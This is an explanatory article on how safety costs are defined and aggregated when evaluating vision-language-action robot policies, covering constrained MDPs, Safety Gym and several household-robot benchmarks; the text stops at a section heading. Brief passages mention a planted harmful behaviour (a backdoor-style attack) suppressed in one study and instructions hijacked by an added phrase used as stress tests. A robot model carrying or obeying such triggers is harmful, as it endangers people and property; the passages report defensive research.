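# Constraint-violation costs in the evaluation of robot policies

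## What is a constraint cost, and where does the convention come from?

A constraint cost is a penalty recorded each time a robot does something unsafe. Evaluators record it separately from the score for completing the task. The practice comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while staying within limits on harm. Evaluators now apply it to robots that learned in other ways.

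Suppose a robot arm is told to put a bowl on a shelf. It lifts the bowl, knocks a glass while swinging the bowl across the counter, and sets the bowl on the shelf. The usual success score depends only on whether the bowl is on the shelf, so this run scores 1 and the collision isn't recorded. An evaluator who also kept a cost, adding 1 for every controller tick during which the arm touched the glass, might record "success 1, cost 3".

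The program driving such an arm is often a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a learned model that maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) write it as a conditional distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the observations up to time $t$ and the instruction $l$. Most of these models learn by imitation. Training raises the probability of the actions that an expert took in recorded demonstrations, so the policy learns to avoid breaking a glass only to the extent that the demonstrators avoided it.

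A rollout, also called an episode, is one recorded run of a policy on one task, from start to success, failure or time-out. It consists of control steps. At each step, the robot executes an action, and an evaluator can record a reward for progress on the task and a cost for anything unsafe.

Rollouts like the one with the glass are common. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated rollouts on two standard benchmarks for eight kinds of violation, including hard contact, pushing a bystander object aside and the arm hitting itself. On tabletop tasks, fifteen of the eighteen policies tested succeeded more than 90% of the time but still broke a safety rule in 18 to 28% of their rollouts. On kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful rollouts were unsafe successes, in which the robot completed the task but violated at least one constraint on the way. Fan and colleagues acknowledge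 that simulated contact forces are partly an artefact of the physics engine. However, in their small pilot on a real arm, 4 of the 26 successes were unsafe, even though the pilot covered only two kinds of violation.

### Why the motion has to be judged

A VLA policy usually can't refuse a request in words, as a chatbot can, because its output is a stream of motor commands. One exception is *RationalVLA*, in which Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) joined a vision-language model to a separate motor policy and trained the pair to answer a defective instruction with an apology and an internal reject signal. They built it because, in their account, ordinary VLA models largely lose their ability to reason in language in learning to move.

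Without a reply to read, an unfinished task is weak evidence of restraint. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight VLA models instructions that could not be carried out as stated, for instance because the named object was missing. Completion of the original task fell by at least 17.3 percentage points for every model. But when a model had completed the valid version of a task and failed the invalid one, the arm often still headed for the original target along much the same early path and fumbled later.

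*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the same ambiguity by logging how far a robot gets towards a hazardous outcome. The log records when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, when the robot reaches a nearly irreversible pose, and when it completes the act. A robot that holds still triggers none of these events. If a robot makes the whole dangerous motion and then drops the object, it counts as having committed to the act, although a success score would show only a failure.

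Stopping a robot partway through a task can also cause harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one policy began a forbidden task and a second policy, trained to suppress it, took over. Some of the second policies left the task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding. In a test with a planted harmful behaviour, one suppression method cut the attack's success rate from 87.5% to zero, but 22.5% of rollouts still contained a physical incident such as a dropped object. Task completion therefore doesn't show whether a rollout was safe, so evaluators need a step-by-step record of what physically happened.

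### The formal model

The standard mathematics for such a record is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), usually credited to a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, one for each thing the agent should avoid. The value $c_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the per-step cost, often 1 if something unsafe happens at that step and 0 otherwise. Adding the per-step costs of one rollout gives its episodic cost, and the average over all the rollouts that a policy $\pi$ might produce is the expected episodic cost:

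$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Each cost has a budget $d_i$, the amount that a policy may incur and still count as safe. The policies that respect every budget form the feasible set,

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i,\ i = 1, \dots, k\},$$

and the best policy is the member of this set with the highest expected reward, $\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_r(\pi)$.

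The constraint applies to the average cost over rollouts, so a feasible policy can still do damage in some of them. Suppose the budget for touching glasses is 1. A policy that touches a glass for three steps in every fourth rollout, and never otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.75 and satisfies the constraint. Stricter variants limit the probability of a high-cost rollout or the average cost of the worst rollouts.

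The other property is that no amount of reward can make an infeasible policy feasible, and cost does not affect how feasible policies are ranked. Policies with expected costs of 0.2 and 0.9 both satisfy a budget of 1, so they are ranked only by reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) defends this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost does not make a system meaningfully safer. This is easier to accept for the distance a robot keeps from a wall than for the number of glasses it breaks, since breaking one fewer is always better.

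### Safety Gym

The working convention dates from 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, published Safety Gym with their paper. Safety Gym is a suite of simulated environments in which a simple robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The clutter consists of hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins.

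At every step the software returns the reward and, separately, one cost for each kind of clutter the designer has chosen to penalise. It also returns an aggregate cost, which the user can set to either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that is 1 if any of them is above zero. If a robot stands in a hazard circle and touches a vase at the same moment, the separate costs are 1 and 1, the sum is 2 and the indicator is 1. Ray and colleagues used the indicator in their own evaluation, which combined all the safety requirements into a single constraint with a single budget. This is simple and avoids having to decide how to weigh contact with a vase against contact with a gremlin, but the total no longer shows what the robot hit, or whether it hit two things at once.

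The interface assigns a cost only to events that someone has listed as violations. In the easier version of the goal task, for example, a vase stands on the floor, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it.

The cost is kept separate from the reward because subtracting a fixed penalty for each collision may not prevent unsafe behaviour. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the release, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The constrained approach is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

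The paper argues that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also doesn't guarantee safety during training, which matters if the robot is learning among people. Lagrangian methods, a family of training algorithms, adjust the penalty during training. They maximise $f(\theta) - \lambda g(\theta)$, where $f$ is the expected reward, $g$ is the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises as long as $g$ is positive.

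In the experiments, reducing excess cost also greatly reduced reward, a tradeoff that a single combined score would have hidden. Ray and colleagues used PPO, a common learning algorithm that ignores costs, as the reference and set both its reward and its excess cost to 1.0. Averaged over all eighteen constrained environments, adding the adjustable penalty lowered the excess cost to 0.026 and the reward to 0.24.

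Some of this reasoning doesn't apply to a policy whose training is finished, since nobody is tuning a penalty any more, but the argument against combining success and cost into one score still holds. Under a score of "success minus 0.1 per unit of cost", the arm that hit the glass gets 0.7, and an arm that stopped before finishing the task, without hitting the glass, gets 0. The ranking depends entirely on the 0.1, which has no obvious source.

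### An objection about misspecified costs

Ray and colleagues also discussed the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what an agent should do. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that designers will specify the wrong objective and the agent will pursue it faithfully. In constrained learning, designers must still specify a reward, along with a set of costs, and an error in either yields an unsafe agent.

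They reply that constraints are compatible with the main alternative, learning objectives from human judgements, because the same techniques can learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do makes the prohibitions easier to learn and reuse. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another.

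This answers the objection that constraints are useless, but not the objection that they can be misspecified. If nobody lists the glass, the arm can hit it without penalty. The conjecture about reuse also holds better for some costs than for others. Fan and colleagues penalise a robot for tilting an object while carrying it, since a tilted cup spills, but they had to switch that rule off when the robot slid a bottle into a wine rack, which requires tilting. Because their rules apply to a whole rollout, switching one off can also hide a bad tilt earlier in the same task. A cost for striking a human needs few such exceptions, but most household costs need more, as the tilt cost does.

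Safety Gym supplies per-step costs but doesn't set a limit on their total. Ray and colleagues left that limit to the system's human designer, and treated the one in their own experiments, 25 per episode, as an experimental setting. A Safety Gym cost of 20 is therefore neither safe nor unsafe until someone sets a limit.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium*, using a maintained version of its physics simulator, and added robots, tasks, camera-only environments and settings with several agents. They also released a library of 16 safe-learning algorithms to run on it.

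### Violation threshold and cost budget

The literature uses the word "threshold" for two different settings. One is the violation threshold, the physical value beyond which a step counts as a violation. In robot benchmarks, for example, Fan and colleagues count a violation when contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a bystander object moves more than 5 millimetres, a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees, or the torque at a joint passes 87 newton-metres. The other is the cost budget, which is applied afterwards and limits how much episodic cost a policy may accumulate. Ray and colleagues call this budget, $d_i$, a threshold, and Ji and colleagues write of "cost thresholds".

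Suppose the bowl strikes the edge of the shelf and the contact force is 240, 230 and 210 newtons on three successive steps. With a violation threshold of 200 newtons, the episodic cost is 3. With a threshold of 250 newtons, the cost of the same motion is 0. If the threshold stays at 200 newtons and every rollout has the same cost of 3, the policy counts as safe under a budget of 5 but unsafe under a budget of 2.

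The violation threshold strongly affects real scores. Fan and colleagues rescored the same tabletop rollouts with different force limits, and the average share of safe rollouts was 60.9% at 100 newtons, 78.1% at 200 and 87.0% at 500. They count a rollout as safe only if it has no violations. This amounts to a budget of zero for every rollout, which is much stricter than a budget on the average across rollouts.

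### From training algorithms to finished policies

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium exist to compare training algorithms. Ray and colleagues therefore measured both the cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training, because a robot that learns in the real world does damage while it learns. Evaluators of VLA policies typically start from a model that someone else has already trained. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, keeps the policy's weights fixed and compares ways of selecting its actions on household navigation and fetching tasks. It reports mean cumulative cost alongside success, violations and episode length, using 160 to 200 episodes per method on each task.

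Episodic cost is more often called "cumulative cost" in this literature, and the term's meaning varies slightly between benchmarks. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a weighted sum over the steps of one rollout, and starts counting cost when the robot comes close to a violation. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), "Cumulative Safety Cost" is a mean over episodes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* credits Safety Gym and its successor with helping to popularise the reporting of performance and cost together.

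With a finished policy, the mathematical question changes as well. A training algorithm searches the feasible set for its best member. An evaluator has one policy and wants to know whether it belongs to the set, and can only estimate the answer by averaging the episodic costs of $N$ recorded rollouts:

$$\hat{J}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_n} c\big(s_t^{(n)}, a_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Many policies are trained without any cost. Fan and colleagues note that the models they tested were trained to reduce errors in their actions or end positions, with no term for contact force or disturbed objects. They also tried using the safety scores in training. From 1,600 rollouts of one policy they built 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting state, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over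 three training runs, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

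## Which hazards do benchmarks for household robots charge for?

Benchmarks assign costs only to the violations they list, and the lists for household robots differ a good deal. This is partly because some benchmarks test a robot that drives through a home and others test an arm at a table or kitchen counter. Also, some teams built new scenes around the hazards they wanted to measure, while others wrote rules for scoring existing tasks.

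### Driving through a home

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Safety-CHORES, a set of tasks for a mobile robot with an arm. (SafeVLA-Bench is separate work.) Safety-CHORES runs in AI2-THOR, a photorealistic simulator of household rooms, and draws on 150,000 home layouts generated by ProcTHOR. The robot has up to 600 steps to find a named object in the home, pick up an object from a surface in front of it, or do both in turn. The team tested several versions of SPOC, a policy trained by imitation in simulated homes. They also tested versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and Poliformer, a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning alone.

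A robot incurs a cost in five situations, which the paper calls safety-critical components:

- Corners: the robot collides with something in a confined space. The software counts the reachable and unreachable points on the map within a set radius, and treats the space as confined if too few are reachable.
- Blind spots: the robot collides with an object that its cameras saw earlier but can't see now.
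- Fragile collections: the robot touches and disturbs an object that stands in a dense cluster of movable objects.
- Critical points: the robot disturbs a precariously placed object, such as a knife balanced on a table edge. To find such objects, the software gives everything in the scene a slight push, notes what moves, and then restores the scene.
- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches and disturbs an item from a prohibited list, such as a gas canister or a saw.

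Each component is a predicate, a test that returns 1 if something unsafe has happened and 0 otherwise. Corners and dangerous equipment use a state-action predicate, which depends on a single step. It is the product of three conditions, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false:

$$\phi(s,a) = R(s,a)\cdot P_a(a)\cdot P_s(s)$$

For a corner, $P_s$ is true if the robot is in a confined space, $P_a$ is true if the action is a movement, and $R$ is true if that movement causes a collision or leaves the robot stuck. All three must hold at the same step.

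The other components use a trajectory-level predicate, because no single step contains all the evidence:

$$\psi(\tau)=1 \iff \exists\, t_0,\dots,t_k:\ \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k} E_i(s_{t_i},a_{t_i})\ \land\ R_{\text{temporal}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded run, each $E_i$ is an event at a particular step, and $R_{\text{temporal}}$ is the relation that must hold between the events in time. Suppose the robot sees a stool at step 40, loses sight of it while turning, and hits it at step 55. The record of step 55 shows only a collision, but it counts as a blind-spot violation because the robot had seen the stool earlier and could have remembered it. Either kind of violation adds 1 to the cost.

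A collision with a stool in plain view in the middle of a room is neither a corner violation nor a blind-spot violation. The definitions of the violations don't always match their names. In the paper's pseudocode, the check for a fragile collection depends on how densely movable objects are grouped, not on their material, so it can count a heap of cushions but not a crystal vase standing alone.

To test whether five components were enough, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for other kinds of unsafe behaviour in recorded runs. They chose five of its suggestions: misuse of electrical appliances, repetitive movement such as spinning, getting stuck in doorways, knocking things down, and hitting walls. The original components had already flagged 95 to 100% of the violations in these new categories. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 may mostly have been relabelling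 events that the original components had already caught. About 95% of the repetitive movement overlapped with the original list of collisions and disturbed objects, even though spinning on the spot need not involve any contact.

A policy's cost depends on the scenes it is tested in as well as on the list of hazards. Under identical checks, the policies' costs were often more than twice as high in Safety-CHORES as in ordinary simulated homes, which lack its deliberately awkward corners and crowded surfaces.

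### Working at a table or counter

Lyu and colleagues built the 66 scenarios of ForesightSafety-VLA in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and used five robot bodies. They modified ordinary manipulation tasks by adding dangers such as hot cookware, tightening limits such as the minimum gap to a fragile object, and requiring actions in a certain order, such as steadying a container before pouring. They published full results for four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, RDT, Diffusion Policy and ACT) and partial results for six more.

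The costs fall into five physical categories. Four compare a measurement with a limit: contact force or torque, distance to a heated or energised zone, clearance to an obstacle or table edge, and separation between the robot's two arms. The fifth covers actions the robot takes before their preconditions are met.

For each category, the software computes a margin, the signed distance between the current state and a violation. If the force limit is 30 newtons, for example, the margin is 8 at 22 newtons and −5 at 35 newtons, which is a violation. The software monitors side effects in the same way, including contact with protected objects, excessive displacement of distractor objects, and signs that a carried container would have spilled.

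The other eight of the paper's 13 safety categories are stress tests with no cost of their own. Four alter the instruction, which may be unsafe, contradictory, ambiguous, or hijacked by an added phrase. The other four alter the camera images by changing the lighting, viewpoint or visibility, or by adding an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a vision model. Lyu and colleagues applied such changes to ten of the 66 scenarios and determined the cost from the same physical measurements as before.

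This avoids counting one harm twice. Dim light injures nobody by itself, and if it leads the arm into a hot pan, the contact is counted under heat. The drawback is that an unsafe instruction adds to the cost only if carrying it out crosses a physical limit or causes a listed side effect. A robot told to leave a fork in a microwave could do so without adding to the cost, provided it moved gently and kept its distance from obstacles.

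For SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues recorded runs on two existing sets of tasks, LIBERO for tabletops and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens, and scored the recordings. They left the tasks unchanged and did no extra training, so the success rates remain comparable with published ones. They tested 24 policies, 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, with three on both.

They derived their list by reasoning that a robot in a room without people can affect only the surroundings, the object it is handling, and itself. The eight families of constraint are:

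- for the surroundings, excessive force between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, or in any contact at all, and excessive movement of a bystander object;
- for the handled object, too much tilt during transport, and a downward slip of more than 2 centimetres in the gripper;
- for the robot, excessive joint torque, and contact between parts of its own arm.

Each threshold had to come from a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier reference, not from the behaviour of the policies under test. This rule excluded a ninth candidate, a limit on the twisting load at a contact, because the team couldn't find a defensible number for it, although the check was easy to run on existing recordings.

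Two of the eight families, joint torque and slipping, recorded no violations in 22,500 simulated episodes. But in all four unsafe successes in the team's small pilot with a real arm, the object slipped or fell early and still landed in the box. The pilot used a cheap arm and a different criterion (any slide visible on video), so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even so, the absence of slipping violations in simulation is weak evidence that a real gripper will keep hold of an object.

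### When a constraint applies to a task

A rule that makes sense for one task can forbid another task. Safety-CHORES applies its five components to every task, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. SafeVLA-Bench tags each task with what it involves, and a rule applies if the task has all of the rule's required tags and none of its invalidating tags.

Some exclusions exist because the robot must break the rule to complete the task. Inserting a bottle into the wine rack, for example, requires tilting it about 60 degrees. To open a drawer, the arm has to pull on it and move it, so Fan and colleagues switch off the rules on bystander movement and on force between arm and furniture.

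Other tasks have nothing for a given rule to protect. For example, the robot may tilt an empty bowl or a sealed carton freely because neither can spill. A rule also can't be applied if the recordings lack the signal it needs. LIBERO's recordings, for instance, don't separate contact with furniture from other contact. As a result, only three to seven of the eight rules are active on any one task, and a "safe" run on a task with three active rules has passed an easier test than one on a task with seven.

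The remaining rules may still penalise contact that a task requires. On four of 58 tasks, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. On one of the four, moving an object from a drawer to a kitchen counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether such tasks require the contact or whether the rule should be relaxed for them. Until someone settles that, a violation on one of these tasks is weak evidence against a particular policy.

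Another approach is to write the constraints into the file that defines each task, as *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. Five of the benchmark's 11 task suites are devoted to safety, and in these a robot has to avoid fixed and moving obstacles and other hazards. The task files use VLA-Arena's own language, CBDDL, which adds safety constraints to a standard notation for a task's starting state and goal. The software sums a cost over the run.

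*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same notation. Its files state conditions that must hold at every step, such as a collision-free margin between the robot and an obstacle, and specify random variation in layout, lighting and camera position. The benchmark's 75 tasks form five suites: grasping objects in a safe place, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a hand that is holding something, and recognising unsafe instructions. The team trained eight VLA policies on collision-free demonstrations and tested them on the four physical suites. On the instruction suite, they tested two models that reason in language. A run counts as a success only if it is safe.

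Task files avoid penalising necessary acts, because their author knows what the task requires. But they penalise only the hazards that the author thought to include.

*SafeManip* (2026) ties each rule to a triggering event. It evaluates seven policies on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks, with rules in eight physical and semantic categories. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and duration, with operators such as "always" and "until". For example, a rule could state that once the gripper has lifted a full cup, the cup must stay upright until it is back on a surface. This rule does not apply to a run where the robot never lifts the cup.

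*SafeManip* divides the number of violations by the number of times a rule came into force. Otherwise, a policy that rarely lifts anything could look better at carrying cups than one that lifts them often.

### Comparing the lists

The table compares four of the suites by their main hazard categories. A dash means that none of the suite's main categories covers the hazard.

| Hazard | Safety-CHORES | ForesightSafety-VLA | SafeVLA-Bench | LIBERO-Safety |
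|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting or nearing an obstacle | Collision in a confined space, or with an object seen earlier but now out of view | Clearance below a minimum | Only if contact is too forceful | Loss of the collision-free margin |
| Hard contact | — | Force or torque above a limit | Force above 200 N | — |
| Disturbing other objects | Objects in dense clusters or unstable positions | Excessive displacement (side effect) | Movement of more than 5 mm | — |
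| Mishandling the target object | — | Signs of a spill (side effect) | Tilt above 15°, slip above 2 cm | Grasp outside the safe region |
| Heat and dangerous equipment | Contact with listed items | Entry into a heated or energised zone | — | — |
| Strain or contact within the robot | — | Two arms too close together | Joint torque above 87 N·m, arm self-contact | — |
| Wrong order of actions | — | Precondition not met | — | — |
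| Harm to people | — | — | — | Simulated people and hands |
| Unsafe instructions | — | Used to stress the policy, with no separate cost | — | Separate suite |

The navigation list consists mostly of collisions, and one item depends on what the robot has seen. The manipulation lists rely more on physical measurements, in newtons, millimetres and degrees. Scale is one reason for the difference. In Safety-CHORES, the base moves 20 centimetres at a time and the arm at least 2, so a 5-millimetre limit would make little sense.

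The typical accidents differ too. Zhang and colleagues broke down the cost of a SPOC policy trained only by imitation, and corners and blind spots made up 94% of it. The breakdown is apparently for the navigation task, since the total matches. In the kitchen runs of Fan and colleagues, the most common violations were tilting a carried object (47% of the runs in which the rule applied) and contact above the force limit (40%). A bystander object moved too far in only 5%. On tabletops, a bystander object moved too far in 10%, close to the 12% for excessive force.

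### A cup pushed 8 millimetres

Suppose a robot reaches past a cup to pick up a bowl and pushes the cup 8 millimetres across the table. The contact is light and the cup stays upright.

SafeVLA-Bench counts it as a violation if the robot pushes a bystander object, such as a cup, more than 5 millimetres. If the task is to open a drawer behind the cup, the rule is off and the same push does not count as a violation. Fan and colleagues also tried a 10-millimetre limit, which raised the average share of safe tabletop runs from 78.1% to 80.3%.

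In Safety-CHORES, a robot that pushes a cup may incur a cost if the cup stands in a dense group of objects, is close to toppling, or is no longer in view. The push incurs no cost if the cup is stable, alone and in plain view, and the robot isn't in a confined space.

ForesightSafety-VLA penalises "excessive" displacement, but Lyu and colleagues don't specify how much is excessive. A robot could also incur a cost without moving a cup, by coming too close to it if it counts as an obstacle or by touching it if it is a protected object.

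The 8 millimetres don't matter in LIBERO-Safety. If the task file treats the cup as an obstacle, any contact breaks the collision-free margin. If the file doesn't mention the cup, the robot can push it without penalty. The outcome in VLA-Arena also depends on the constraints in the task's file. The outcome in *SafeManip* is uncertain because Fan and colleagues, who compared the suites from public descriptions, list its thresholds as unpublished.

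A report that a policy "disturbed no objects" therefore means little without the name of the suite, the task and the limit.

### What most lists leave out

People are the most serious omission. Of the four suites in the table, only LIBERO-Safety includes them, as simulated figures and as hands holding objects. Cui and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including VLA-Arena, for focusing on simple, inanimate obstacles.

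A cost of zero in ForesightSafety-VLA or SafeVLA-Bench is no evidence about how a policy behaves near a person, though the terminology can obscure this. The "collaborative" category in ForesightSafety-VLA concerns the distance between the robot's own two arms. The 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench comes from ISO/TS 15066, a standard for contact between robots and people, but Fan and colleagues apply it in scenes without people.

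Household-robot benchmarks penalize spills only indirectly, through proxies such as tilt. A 15-degree tilt limit applies equally to a full cup and a nearly empty one, though only the full cup is likely to spill at that angle.

Only ForesightSafety-VLA has a separate category for heat, which was the hardest of its five categories. Of the four fully tested policies, the strongest safely completed 35% of its runs in the heat scenarios and 47% in the scenarios about the order of actions. The weakest safely completed 12% and 27%. A benchmark without heat scenarios may therefore make policies look safer than they are.

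These gaps partly reflect what simulators record. Fan and colleagues found that a new rule based on an existing signal took fewer than 100 lines of code and no new runs. A rule about people, spilled contents or heat would need new instrumentation and, if the recordings lacked the necessary data, new runs. Fan and colleagues point to OopsieVerse, a 2026 benchmark that estimates mechanical, thermal and liquid damage, but developers have to build its damage model into the simulator and set each object's damage parameters by hand.

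Delayed harm is harder to include, because the cost stops accumulating when the run ends. A robot that sets a pan half over the edge of a stove and then finishes its task usually incurs no cost, even if the pan would fall a minute later. The critical-point check in Safety-CHORES comes closest to covering this. In the pseudocode, it flags any object that has changed and now moves at a slight push, which could include a pan the robot has just put down badly. But the written definition covers only already precarious objects that the robot then destabilises.

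## How does one rollout become one cost figure?

The list of hazards determines which steps of a rollout incur a cost. The costs form a trace with one number per control step, most of them zero. To compare policies, an evaluator must reduce each trace to a single figure, and the common ways of doing this can lead to different conclusions about how much worse one rollout was than another, or whether it was worse at all.

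In this example, two rollouts each last 400 steps, recorded at 20 steps per second. In rollout A, the arm strikes a shelf and the contact force reaches 450 newtons for one step. In rollout B, the robot carries a cup and tilts it to 16 degrees for 60 steps, or three seconds. The violation thresholds are 200 newtons and 15 degrees, as in the work of Fan and colleagues, and every violating step has a cost of 1.

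Both violations begin at step 100. Each threshold has a warning zone just short of it, starting at 150 newtons for the force and 12 degrees for the cup's tilt. The cup is in its warning zone for 20 steps while tipping over and another 20 while coming back up, but the force jumps straight past its zone.

In the formulas below, the steps run from 0 to $T-1$, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ (with $c_{-1}=0$), $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.99, $m_t$ is the margin, and $\epsilon$ is the width of the warning zone.

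| Figure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t c_t$ | 1 | 60 |
| Discounted sum | $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$ | 0.37 | 16.6 |
| Cost per step | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t$ | 0.0025 | 0.15 |
| Any violation | $\max_t c_t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Separate events | $\sum_t \mathbf{1}[c_t=1,\ c_{t-1}=0]$ | 1 | 1 |
| Longest unbroken run | $\max\{b-a+1 : c_a=\dots=c_b=1\}$ | 1 | 60 |
| Exposure time | $\sum_t \mathbf{1}[m_t<\epsilon]$ | 1 | 100 |

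B's summed cost is 60 times A's, but the two rollouts have the same number of events. None of the seven figures ranks A as worse, although the blow in A exceeded its threshold by 250 newtons and the cup in B exceeded its threshold by only one degree. All seven ignore how far a violation goes past its threshold. Measuring that requires a cost that can take values other than 0 and 1.

### Plain and discounted sums

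Researchers usually report the plain sum. Ray and colleagues used it in Safety Gym, and Zhang and colleagues use it for household robots. Zhang and colleagues add over constraint types as well as steps, so a step at which the robot violates two constraints has a cost of 2.

Reinforcement learning theory often uses a discounted sum, which multiplies a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the three-second tilt in rollout B costs 45.3 if it begins at step 0, 16.6 at step 100 and 2.2 at step 300. Discounting has mathematical uses in training, such as keeping the total finite when a task has no fixed end. It makes little sense for judging a finished rollout, because a late spill is as bad as an early one.

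A paper can use both sums. Zhang and colleagues define their safety constraint with a discounted sum and train with a discount factor of 0.99, but they report cumulative cost as a plain sum. Readers therefore can't directly compare a limit from the formal definition with the reported costs.

### Cost per step

Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives a cost rate. Ray and colleagues, who computed it over a whole training run, called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

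Their main argument was that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A rate is also easier to interpret than a total and allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They preferred it to counting only the cost above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whichever side of the budget they fall on. Finally, the rate has a simple relation to the budget. If $\rho_c$ is the cost rate, $T_{ep}$ the average episode length and $d$ the budget, then the average episode stayed within budget when

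$$\rho_c\, T_{ep} \le d.$$

They also acknowledged two weaknesses of the rate. A very long training run can "average away" bad behaviour near its start. And a run whose cost swings between high and low can have the same rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly worse.

Both weaknesses also apply to a single rollout. If the robot in rollout B stood still for another 400 steps after righting the cup, its cost per step would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, even though just as much liquid would be on the floor. If the 60 violating steps were instead scattered through the original rollout rather than consecutive, the cost per step would still be 0.15.

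### Limits in different units

A cost rate and a sum need different limits, and papers don't always make clear which one they mean. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, trained simulated and real wheeled robots to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They set the limit at 0.025 per step, which their results tables give as 25 because each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Their formal definition applies the limit to the discounted sum and divides it by $1-\gamma$, which gives 2.5 for their discount factor of 0.99.

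The equivalence depends on the episode length. In a 200-step episode, a rate of 0.025 allows a total cost of 5, so an evaluator who kept the limit of 25 would allow five times as much, or 0.125 per step. This can change whether a policy passes. If the cup in rollout B had been tilted for only 20 of the 400 steps, the total cost of 20 would be within the limit of 25, but the rate of 0.05 would be twice the limit of 0.025.

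Researchers reuse the number 25 across tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses it for navigation tasks with 1,000-step episodes, running robots whose episodes vary in length, and a third suite built on another physics simulator. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms within each task, but it doesn't hold the algorithms to the same standard of safety across tasks.

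Hazra and colleagues also define the constraint with a discounted sum. Under that definition, with a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 25 would allow a violation at every fourth step, ten times the rate that Kwon and colleagues allowed. Hazra and colleagues presumably meant the undiscounted sum.

Papers use the name "cumulative cost" for figures in different units. Zhang and colleagues report plain sums over as many as 600 steps, with values such as 13.5 for a navigation policy. Lyu and colleagues report much lower values, from 0.18 to 0.39 for four manipulation policies, because they normalise the cost, apparently by episode length. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore doesn't show which robots were safer.

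### When a rollout ends early

No cost accrues after a rollout ends, so anything that shortens it tends to lower the sum. In the extreme case, the simulator stops at the first violation, so the sum never exceeds 1 and gives the same information as the any-violation figure. A robot whose rollout ends when it drives into a stairwell at step 50 scores 1, while one that spends five steps clipping the edge of a rug it should avoid, then finishes its task, scores 5 if its rollout is allowed to continue.

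Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on MetaDrive, a driving simulator. When the car left the road, the software returned it to the start but kept counting steps, so every test covered 1,000 steps. One policy, trained with a learning algorithm that ignores costs, left the road 7.12 times per test on average, never hit anything and never reached its destination. If each test had ended the first time the car left the road, the policy's cost per test could not have exceeded 1.

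A real car that ends up in a ditch isn't reset to the start of the route, so any costs added after the first departure come from driving that would not have happened. The sum with resets is still a fairer basis for comparing policies than a sum over rollouts of very different lengths.

Dividing the cost by episode length corrects the stairwell example: the robot that fell has a rate of 0.02, while a robot that clipped the rug in a 1,000-step rollout has a rate of 0.005. But it can also penalise speed. If two robots each touch a glass for one step, the one that finishes in 200 steps has twice the cost rate of the one that takes 400. Publishing the episode length next to the cost, as *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* does, lets readers check whether length explains a difference.

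### Counting steps or counting events

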